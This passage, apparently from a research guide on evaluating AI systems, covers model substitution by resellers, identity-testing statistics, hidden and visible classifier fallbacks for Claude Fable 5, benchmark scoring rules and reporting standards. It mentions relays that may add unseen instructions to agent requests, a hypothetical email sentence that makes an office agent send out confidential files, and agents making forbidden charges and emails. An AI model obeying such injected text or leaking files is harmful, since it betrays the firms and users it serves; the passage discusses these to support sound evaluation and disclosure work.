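The team tested eight models on each of three shadow APIs and compared them with the official APIs. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through all three shadow APIs. Some harmfulness scores were about 0.23 points below the official model's, and others were nearly double. A safety paper that used these shadow APIs could therefore have made the named model look either safer or more dangerous than it was.

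To look for substitution, the team used a *fingerprinting* program, which sends specially written prompts and compares the answers with stored profiles of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed, and three more (12.50%) gave answers unusually far from the official model's profile. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, as Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) note in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*

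A fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it. A drop in accuracy could also come from an unstable service or changed settings. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose the three services partly for their popularity and do not extend the results to the other 14. They also did not rerun the experiments in the 187 papers. The 45.83% is a share of tested endpoints, so we can't infer from it how many of those papers reported results for the wrong model.

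### Testing a model's identity from its answers

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. When Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models, the answers were usually right about family and developer but unreliable about size and whether the model had been quantised. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made another company's model misidentify itself.

A better approach is to compare many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, in which the tester assumes that, for each prompt, the service's answers have the same probability distribution as the real model's, and then looks for evidence against that assumption.

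One such test uses a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. The tester counts how many tokens two answers share at the same positions, and averages this similarity over pairs of answers:

MMD² = similarity within set 1 + similarity within set 2 − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose the prompt asks for a random digit. The real model answers 7 in 60% of cases and 3 in the rest, while a substitute answers 7 in 30% and 3 in the rest. Two answers from the real model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two from the substitute match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. One answer from each matches with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. MMD² is then 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. For two sets of answers from the same model, it would be zero, apart from chance variation.

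To allow for chance, the tester pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two sets and recalculates MMD². If hardly any random split gives a value as large as the original, the two original sets probably have different sources.

The test works less well when the substitute is very similar to the real model. For the smaller models, Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantised copies in fewer than 20% of trials, and often in only about 5%, the rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider. They also trained programs to recognise a model's writing. Earlier research had used this method to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but these programs scored close to 50%, no better than guessing, at distinguishing a model from its quantised copy.

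Detection is harder still when a service mixes in answers from the real model. MMD² is proportional to the square of the substituted share, so if the service in the digit example used the substitute for only 30% of requests, MMD² would fall from 0.18 to 0.016. A seller could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, so the service would pass a test made of such questions.

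IRIS, the method that Zhang, Zhang and Qin published in July 2026, is designed to detect partial substitution, which they call *dilution*. It prompts the service for coin flips, digits and other random strings, because models show characteristic biases when generating them. It then counts *tells*, answers that would be unusual for the real model, and estimates the share of requests the substitute answered, using the same correction as for a scanner's false alarms. If tells make up 2% of the real model's answers, 42% of the substitute's and 14% of the service's, the substitute answered about (14 − 2) / (42 − 2), or 30%, of requests.

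As with planted violations, rare substitutions take many more tests to catch. Even if a substitute model could be identified from any single answer, a tester would need nine probes for a 95% chance of catching one that answers 30% of requests, and 299 for one that answers 1%.

IRIS scored 0.99 at separating models within one family, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On commercial models, it detected a 30% dilution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. The 85% average includes only pairs of models that the probes could already tell apart reasonably well.

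In a live test, IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to real differences in quantisation and software. A flag can therefore mean that a provider runs the right model differently, which may matter to a researcher but isn't fraud.

IRIS needs a trusted source of the real model's answers and profiles of the likely substitutes. It can flag a substitute it has no profile for, but it can't name that model and gives only a minimum for the substituted share. A safety researcher would also want to know about changes in temperature or reasoning effort, but IRIS isn't meant to detect them, since a seller who charges by the token gains nothing from making them.

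In the most recent study of resellers, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked factual questions that the official model answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong. In the first round, the test flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price and two of the other ten. This suggests that cheap relays are riskier, but with so few relays the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

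Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Seven gained or lost a flag, so a relay that passes before an experiment may fail by the end. They did not choose the relays at random, and their test can't identify the model behind a difference. Changed instructions or stored answers could also cause a difference.

Two other findings matter for agents even if the model is the right one. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls although the request had disabled tools. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. These relays might count tokens differently, or they might have added text to the request. If they added text, an agent could be following instructions that the researchers had never seen.

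### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Researchers who buy directly from the developer can also get answers from another model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights, but only a few vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra *classifiers*, programs that check requests for restricted subjects.

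The extra classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of leading language models. Anthropic treated the last of these differently at launch.

| Subject | At launch | After the change of 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying attempts | visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 in the apps; on the API, a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback | the same |
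| Development of leading language models | Fable 5 answered, but Anthropic limited its effectiveness without telling the user | visible, on the same terms as the other subjects |

The fallback to Opus 4.8 was therefore visible from the first day, and a notice in the apps identified the model that had answered. The intervention Anthropic hid was in Fable 5 itself. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card's statement that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model" in these cases. Anthropic would instead use methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity with steering vectors.

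A response that named Fable 5 would have been correct in these cases, so checking the model's name could not have revealed the interference. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the interference would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share would probably have been much higher in a test of the model's ability to do AI research, because such a test might well include building training systems, one of the restricted tasks.

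After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust enough takes time, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner (Willison, 2026). It called choosing the hidden one "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, and in the current version only the list of changes at the front shows that the first version was different.

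### What a response shows now

The top-level "model" field in an API response names the model that answered. If a developer requests Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answers, the field contains claude-opus-4-8. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide written for Anthropic by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), states that this was already the case at launch. The response also contains a marker where one model hands over to another, and a list called usage.iterations with an entry for each attempt.

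Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, in a version from November 2026, describes several ways in which a log could still be wrong:

- After a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. These responses have no marker, because no model declined. The "model" field and usage.iterations still show who answered.
- In a streamed response, which arrives piece by piece, the first piece names the requested model. If the classifier steps in halfway, the second model continues from the text so far. A program that saves only the first name will be wrong, and the answer will contain text from two models.
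- A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model. Anthropic changes its recommendations over time and does not publish the routing for each model, so the same code may use a different fallback a month later.

The API still requires developers to opt in to fallback. If they don't, a flagged request returns a refusal with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". In the apps, switching is on by default, though users can turn it off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the current fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. It also says Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August, so a test run in June might have produced a different number of fallbacks if repeated in September.

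More models now have fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for risky cybersecurity requests. Opus 5.5 does the same and also falls back to Opus 5 for some requests about biology or the development of leading language models.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a customer of the simulated company attached a toxicology report to an email, the office agent could trigger a fallback by opening it, even if its task was only to answer a question about a contract.

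Safety researchers often ask a model to write its private reasoning in a scratchpad before it acts. Anthropic lists this kind of prompt as a common cause of refusals for "reasoning extraction", and it recommends no fallback model for these refusals. An old safety experiment could therefore produce mostly refusals on a new model purely because of the scratchpad prompt.

### How evaluators scored Fable 5

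Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Evaluators encountered fallbacks more often because benchmarks contain far more science and security questions than ordinary use does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how evaluators handled these fallbacks.

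Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's score. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, and the combined score of 64.9 put Fable 5 first.

Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On its overall index, the two scores were nearly the same (75.14% and 74.92%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback (93.18%) and 94th without it (55.56%). The fallback can add points only on questions that Fable 5 refused, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

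Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agent tasks, separates the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. The scaffold, Claude Code, recorded each switch between models in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the tasks.

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed by Fable 5 alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| All tasks, including those with a fallback | 22.0% | 24.0% |

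The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks with a fallback. These figures imply that such tasks made up about 15% of the total, but the article says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The two percentages may count different things, and the article doesn't explain the difference.

ARC Prize declined to run any of its verified tests because Anthropic's rule of keeping all prompts for 30 days would have exposed ARC Prize's private questions.

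### Three scores from one experiment

Suppose a team gives a model 100 tasks. The requested model answers 70 of them and solves 42. The classifiers stop it on the other 30, and the fallback model solves 12 of those.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count only tasks that the requested model answered | 42 / 70 | 60% |
| Count refusals as failures | 42 / 100 | 42% |
| Count an answer from either model | (42 + 12) / 100 | 54% |

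The 54% is the score a user gets with the fallback switched on, and the 42% is the score without it. Only the 60% is meant to measure the requested model's ability, but it leaves out the 30 tasks that the classifiers picked out by subject, which may be harder or easier than the rest. If the requested model had answered those tasks, it could have solved anywhere from none to all 30, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 42% to 72%.

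The team could narrow this down by running the fallback model on all 100 tasks. If it solved 35 of the 70 (50%), compared with 12 of the 30 (40%), the 30 would seem to be harder. If the requested model's lead of ten percentage points also held on the 30, it would solve about 15 of them, for a total of 57%. This is an estimate, because its lead might differ in the restricted subjects.

Selection can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival model without these classifiers solves 46 of the 70 tasks and 12 of the other 30. Its overall score of 58% looks worse than 60%, but it scores 66% on the 70 tasks that both models answered. Agents' Last Exam avoided this mistake by comparing models on the same tasks. GPT-5.5's score was almost the same on both sets, which suggests that the selection barely changed the difficulty.

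A single setting in the harness can decide which of the three scores a team gets. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect normally treats a refusal like any other model output. The run then usually scores zero, like a real failure, and the result is 42%. If the team tells Inspect to treat refusals as errors and to continue after errors, the 30 runs drop out of the average, and the result is 60%. If the team names a fallback model, the result is 54%. Inspect gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting when a team reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the same command could then give 42%.

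For a safety measure, refusals push the result the other way, as they do for a do-nothing agent.

Agent runs are also harder to attribute to one model because each run contains many calls. If each call had an independent 1% chance of falling back to another model, about a third of 40-call runs would include at least one fallback. In such a run, one model could choose the file and another could send it. The team should count these runs separately and check which model made the call that broke the rule.

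### A record for every call

The name of the model at the top of a report is therefore not enough. For each call, the log should record the requested name, the name in the response, the provider and web address, the time, and any fallback. Two calls from an invented office run might look like this:

| Field | Agent's call | Grader's call |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | run 64, call 14 | run 64, grading |
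| Requested name | example-model-2026-05-01 | grader-model-2026-03-10 |
| Reported name | older-model-2025-11-20 | grader-model-2026-03-10 |
| Provider | Example AI, official API address | Example AI, official API address |
| Time (UTC) | 12 October 2026, 09:41:07 | 12 October 2026, 09:58:30 |
| Fallback | yes, category "bio" | none |

The grader needs its own record because it reads the agent's transcript, and a transcript about hacking or dangerous biology may trigger the classifiers too. A different model would then judge some of the runs that matter most. Inspect counts the fallbacks in each run but combines those of the agent, any helper agents and the grader. If the agent and the grader both request the same model, a reader has to check the individual calls to see which of them fell back.

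Inspect stores the served model's name with each output, along with the requested model's name if there was a fallback. According to UK AISI, the API does not return the reason the first model declined once a fallback has answered, but Anthropic's current documentation shows the reason in the handover marker. A team that wants the reason should therefore save the raw responses. UK AISI's page also lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5, while Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 5 as well. These differences suggest that a team should rely on its own responses, since documentation of these features soon goes out of date.

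*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, which runs controlled experiments on agents and already keeps much of this record. It stores the requested model name, the name the provider reports, and the full request for each call. It can also run the experimental conditions in random order. If the provider changes the model halfway through, the change should affect all conditions about equally instead of looking like an effect of whichever condition came last.

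A reported model name is only a claim by whoever sends the response. Wu and colleagues point out that a relay controls this field, so it can return "claude-opus-5" with any answer. A name from an official API is much better evidence because it comes from the company that runs the model. But a correct name doesn't rule out changes around the model, such as the hidden limits on Fable 5.

A team that has to use a relay should say so in its report and run an identity test several times while collecting data. Stronger proof would need the provider's help. Cai and colleagues discuss *trusted execution environments*, secure hardware that can certify which program and model it is running. Until providers offer this, a team can report which model it requested and which name came back, but it can't prove which model ran.

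## Reporting forms, corrections and what may be withheld (2025 and 2026)

Since 2025, public bodies and research groups have published a lot of advice on what teams should tell readers about their experiments. Almost none of it is binding, and much of it predates the problems with fallbacks and scripted runs.

### What the guidance asks for

CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which released a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NIST took comments until 31 March. In July, the International Network's guidance still linked to the draft.

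The draft's nine practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should state what they want to measure, quantify their uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft also covers agents. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, a group that wants certification for agents, praises the draft's treatment of scaffolds, budgets and stopping conditions.

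In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and their co-authors on agent reliability object that the draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They would require several runs of each task and have evaluators report the worst outcomes as well as the average.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives a shorter list of the minimum to report for any evaluation. If a language model does the grading, ISED wants the report to include the model's version and prompt and how far people checked its decisions. ISED also wants the date of the test questions, since the right answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" changes. It recommends a report template from CAISI but says templates must stay flexible.

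The table compares these two documents with the form that Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed for agent runs.

| Subject | NIST draft | ISED | Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | what the test measures and how people will use the result | intent and contexts of use | none |
| Set-up | scaffold, budgets and stopping conditions | model version, settings and prompts | scaffold version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and a digest of the environment |
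| Uncertainty | confidence intervals or standard errors | confidence intervals | none |
| Detailed results | results for each item; transcripts as an emerging practice | none | number of failures of each kind |
| Cost | limits on tokens, time and money | none | tokens, tool calls, time and money spent |
| Limits of the result | qualified claims | limitations and conflicts of interest | none |

Neither ISED nor Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form covers the served model or the purpose of each run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form includes the run date, so a reader could look up what the provider changed around then. But the completed form would look the same whether the requested model had answered every call or a fallback had answered a third of them. A team that used any of these documents as its only checklist could leave out facts that would change its result.

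A report that compares two models should give a confidence interval for the difference between their scores, because the models' separate intervals can overlap even when equally good models would rarely differ by that much. ISED gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100, and notes that because their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. This is right for 100 questions, but not for 1,000. With the same percentages, the 95% intervals would still overlap slightly (about 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%), but a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the models were equally good.

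The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest of these to a binding rule. Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluators set out to test, not a fault in the experiment, and external validity means that it also holds outside the test. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, though not on an academic group that tests an office agent. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but signing is one way for those developers to show that they comply with the Act.

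In their guidelines for academic software engineers, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report the model's version and configuration, the design of the tool built around it, and the prompts and interaction logs. They also recommend including an open model as a baseline. This is useful in any agent study, because if a provider withdraws the commercial model, later researchers can still repeat the open model's half of the comparison.

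### How much published reports leave out

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi used their form to score twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and the other four (HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP) test single answers. For each of five fields, a paper got 1 for full information, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Its overall score was the average of its scores on the fields that applied.

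| Field | Average, eight agent papers | Average, four other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | does not apply |
| Model, settings and run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures by cause | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

A paragraph about typical mistakes earned no credit in the failures field, which requires named categories, a count for each, and a link to the tasks. AgentBench had a table that met these requirements and got the highest agent score, 0.70. SWE-bench and GAIA got the lowest, 0.20.

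The scaffold field raises the agent papers' average, contrary to what Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. It averages 0.44, and without it the overall average would fall from 0.38 to 0.36. The cost field lowers the average, because none of the eight papers reported cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think researchers may leave costs out because high ones make a result look less impressive, though they admit that this is speculation.

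Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect a second scorer might change two or three entries. Changing one by half a point moves the agent average by just over 0.01, so those changes wouldn't close the 0.28 gap between the two groups. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. Two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, did not load in full, so their scores rest on the abstract and the code repository. A paper that introduces a benchmark may also be years older than the results people now quote from it. SWE-bench scored zero for its scaffold partly because it came out before most scaffolds for it existed.

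In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public leaderboards, logs from shared harnesses and contributions from other groups into a database of 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They counted a result as minimally reproducible only if it was reported with its temperature and its limit on output length. Results for agents also had to include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run.

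Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these fields. No agent result included the plan or the limits. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries had none of the basic fields filled in, while the outsiders' entries had 16.6% filled in.

These figures only describe a database, though, and details missing from it may be recorded elsewhere. If a developer gives the temperature in an appendix to a long report, a program that copies scores from a leaderboard won't find it. This seems likely to be part of the explanation, because the rate for developers is exactly 0%. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, also don't let users set a temperature, so an empty field isn't always an omission.

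The same caution applies to the finding that the median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation, equivalent to three of 28 fields. Many of the 28 fields come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no description in that collection, whatever its creators had published. Reuel and colleagues are right that the gaps would appear on any platform that used the same sources, but that doesn't show how much a patient reader could find in the original papers.

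This problem affects their finding about independent checks less. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Chance could explain some of these gaps, because the threshold does not depend on sample size. If an agent solves 83% of a certain kind of task, its scores on two honest runs of 100 independent tasks would differ by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time. Different prompts or settings probably explain other gaps.

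### A fixed form or a flexible one

*Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, describes the basic trade-off between standard and customised formats. A standard format makes documents consistent but may miss details that matter for a particular system, while a customised one can deal with specific risks but makes documents harder to compare.

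Moghadasi and Ghaderi favour a fixed form because software can fill it in. They wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two existing agent programs save a completed form at the end of a run. They found many omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, so they expect automatic recording to help more than stricter peer review. Readers can also notice an empty field much more easily than a missing paragraph.

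A reporting form can fit an unusual study poorly. The original SWE-bench experiment gave models a prompt and had no agent scaffold in the usual sense. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave it 0 for the scaffold but say another scorer could reasonably have marked the field as not applicable, which would have raised its overall score from 0.20 to 0.25. A completed form also doesn't guarantee a sensible experiment. Their checking program would accept a temperature of 999, and they point out that a paper could get full marks for disclosure even if it used the wrong benchmark for its question.

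ISED raises the concern that rigid forms encourage gaming. Researchers who know that a journal counts completed fields have a reason to fill in every one, even with uninformative answers.

Reuel and colleagues chose flexibility because researchers have not widely adopted earlier documentation forms, and filling in another one by hand repeats work they have already done for model reports. *Evaluation Cards* therefore draws on existing records, accepts partial ones and gives no grades. It shows technical readers a list of the missing fields and other readers a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also traces scores to their sources. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on one set, MATH-500.

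People can ignore a voluntary system. The field for a preregistration link was blank for all 635 benchmarks.

A compromise seems possible because the two sides are mostly thinking about different kinds of information. Versions, settings, token counts, and the numbers of planned, crashed and completed runs have the same form in every study, and a harness can record them automatically, so a short fixed list suits them. A person has to explain why the office group counted emails sent instead of attempts, or whether its 100 tasks resemble real office work, and a form field with a word limit would probably make those explanations worse.

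The evaluator's relationship to the developer also belongs on the fixed list. ISED calls for evaluators to disclose it, and *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a structured form for an audit's context, separate from any description of the system. A reader might interpret the office agent's 12% differently if the agent's developer had paid for the study and could have blocked its publication.

### What a team may withhold

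Rollout cards and similar proposals rely on teams publishing most of what they record. Public files let outsiders find the contradiction between text and tool calls in GAP and the faulty tasks in τ-bench. The Princeton University group adds that wrong answer keys can damage some measurements more than others. If an agent confidently solves a task but the key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. When the group removed the τ-bench tasks with known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. Outsiders could not have made that correction to a secret benchmark.

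The group also wants NIST to treat transcripts as a requirement for safety evaluations of agents. When the group read transcripts from τ-bench, it found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

ISED agrees that evaluators should publish as much as they can, but lists three kinds of material that they may have to hold back:

- test data with dangerous content, such as questions and answers about building weapons
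- methods for getting round a model's safeguards, which would give attackers a set of instructions
- test items that might end up in the training data of later models.

Private information is another reason to withhold material. The office group can publish every email because it invented its company, but a team that tested an agent in a real firm's mailbox could not.

For dangerous data, ISED suggests describing how the team built and checked the dataset and giving harmless invented examples. Readers can then judge the method, but they can't check whether the answers are right.

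Test items are a harder problem, because publishing them does harm even when their text is harmless. ISED proposes keeping a large share of them secret and comparing a model's scores on the public and secret parts. Suppose a model scores 85% on 400 public questions and 75% on 100 secret ones of equal difficulty. The ten-point gap suggests that the public questions leaked into the model's training data. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 19 points, so with only 100 secret questions a team would usually miss a smaller effect.

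NIST's new testing programme, AITE, goes further in keeping test data secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, participants submit their models and NIST tests them on unseen data. Most research teams can't test a commercial model this way because they have to send the questions to the provider's servers. ARC Prize refused to run its private tests on Claude Fable 5 for this reason.

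ISED's answer to the conflict between openness and safety is *tiered access*, which means giving different readers different amounts of detail. Suppose the office group found a sentence that, when a customer includes it in an email, nearly always makes the agent send out confidential files. It could divide its material like this:

| Reader | What the group shares |
|---|---|
| The public | the rates, reporting rules and code, the ordinary transcripts, and a general description of the attack with its success rate |
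| Trusted bodies, such as government AI institutes | the complete log, including the sentence |
| The model's developer | the sentence and the affected transcripts, in time to fix the problem |

This protects the firms that use the agent without hiding the whole experiment, but the public has to trust the people in the second row. Government institutes have limited time, and a university researcher who doubts the result may not qualify for access. A team could also call its material dangerous to avoid scrutiny, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

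A team could reduce these problems by withholding individual passages instead of whole logs, and by giving the reason and the number of runs affected. It can usually publish the labels for every run even when it has to remove the text, so that others can still recalculate the rate under another rule. It can also publish a digest of the complete log on the day it publishes the results. A reviewer who gets access to the log a year later can then check whether it is the same file the team had at publication, though not whether its contents were genuine.

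The case for withholding is much weaker for most agent experiments than for these examples. An attacker learns nothing from a transcript in which an agent emails the wrong spreadsheet. Teams should therefore publish everything by default and justify each exception.

### Versions and corrections

Published numbers also change when somebody finds a mistake. In March 2026, METR corrected its time horizon estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's later estimates with an uncorrected figure for an older model would therefore understate the newer model's lead. METR explains how modelling choices affect the estimates in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

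A correction like this can matter more for a trend than for a single score. Suppose one model has a time horizon of one hour and another, released a year later, has a horizon of five hours. That is a doubling time of 5.2 months. If a correction cuts the newer model's estimate by 20%, to four hours, and doesn't change the older model's, the doubling time becomes six months. A forecaster who had copied the old estimate would keep predicting faster progress than the corrected data support.

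ARC Prize rescored ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026, a month after releasing it. In the March version of its paper, the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April version, it was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is small compared with the September scores, but because the top model changed, an article's claim about which model came first may be right for one version of the paper and wrong for the other.

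The studies of reporting also contain small discrepancies. Reuel and colleagues give the size of their database as 101,843 results in the abstract and 101,955 in the main text, and the number of people they interviewed as both 10 and 12. The database may have grown while they were writing. If so, a dated copy would show which figure belongs to which analysis. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that all eight agent papers got 0.5 for identifying their benchmark, but their table gives AgentBench 1.0. Because the individual scores are public, a reader can check that the averages match the table, so the mistake is probably in the sentence.

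The Box Commons criticises the NIST draft for treating an evaluation as a single event, with no advice on when to repeat one. The same gap exists for corrections. The Network's system of version numbers for an evaluation, which separates changes of design from bug fixes, would work equally well for its published results. The office group could then issue a notice like this one:

"In version 1.1 (9 November 2026), we corrected our grader, which had missed confidential text pasted into the body of an email. We rescored all 100 stored runs without running the agent again. The number of runs with a forbidden email rose from 12 to 14, and the 95% interval is now 9% to 22%. Version 1.0 and its scores are still available."

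In the notice, the team states whether the runs, the grader or the calculation changed, so readers know what they can still use. If only the calculation changed, as when a team fits a curve differently, anyone with the individual scores can check the new result. If the grader changed, they also need the transcripts. If the environment was faulty, the team has to run the agent again, and by then the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model. In that case, the honest correction may be to withdraw the number without replacing it.

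Keeping the old version matters because other people will have quoted it. Someone who finds 12% in one article and 14% in another should be able to tell that both came from the same runs. Databases that copy results also need a way to pick up the change. EvalEval, the coalition behind *Evaluation Cards*, has a link on each record for reporting wrong numbers, but somebody has to notice the error first. The platform's field for marking a model or benchmark as out of date was also empty throughout.

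A team should apply a correction to every model it tested, including those whose scores looked plausible. As with the search for faulty τ-bench tasks, checking only the disappointing results would mostly find errors that had lowered scores, so the corrected comparison could be less fair than the original.
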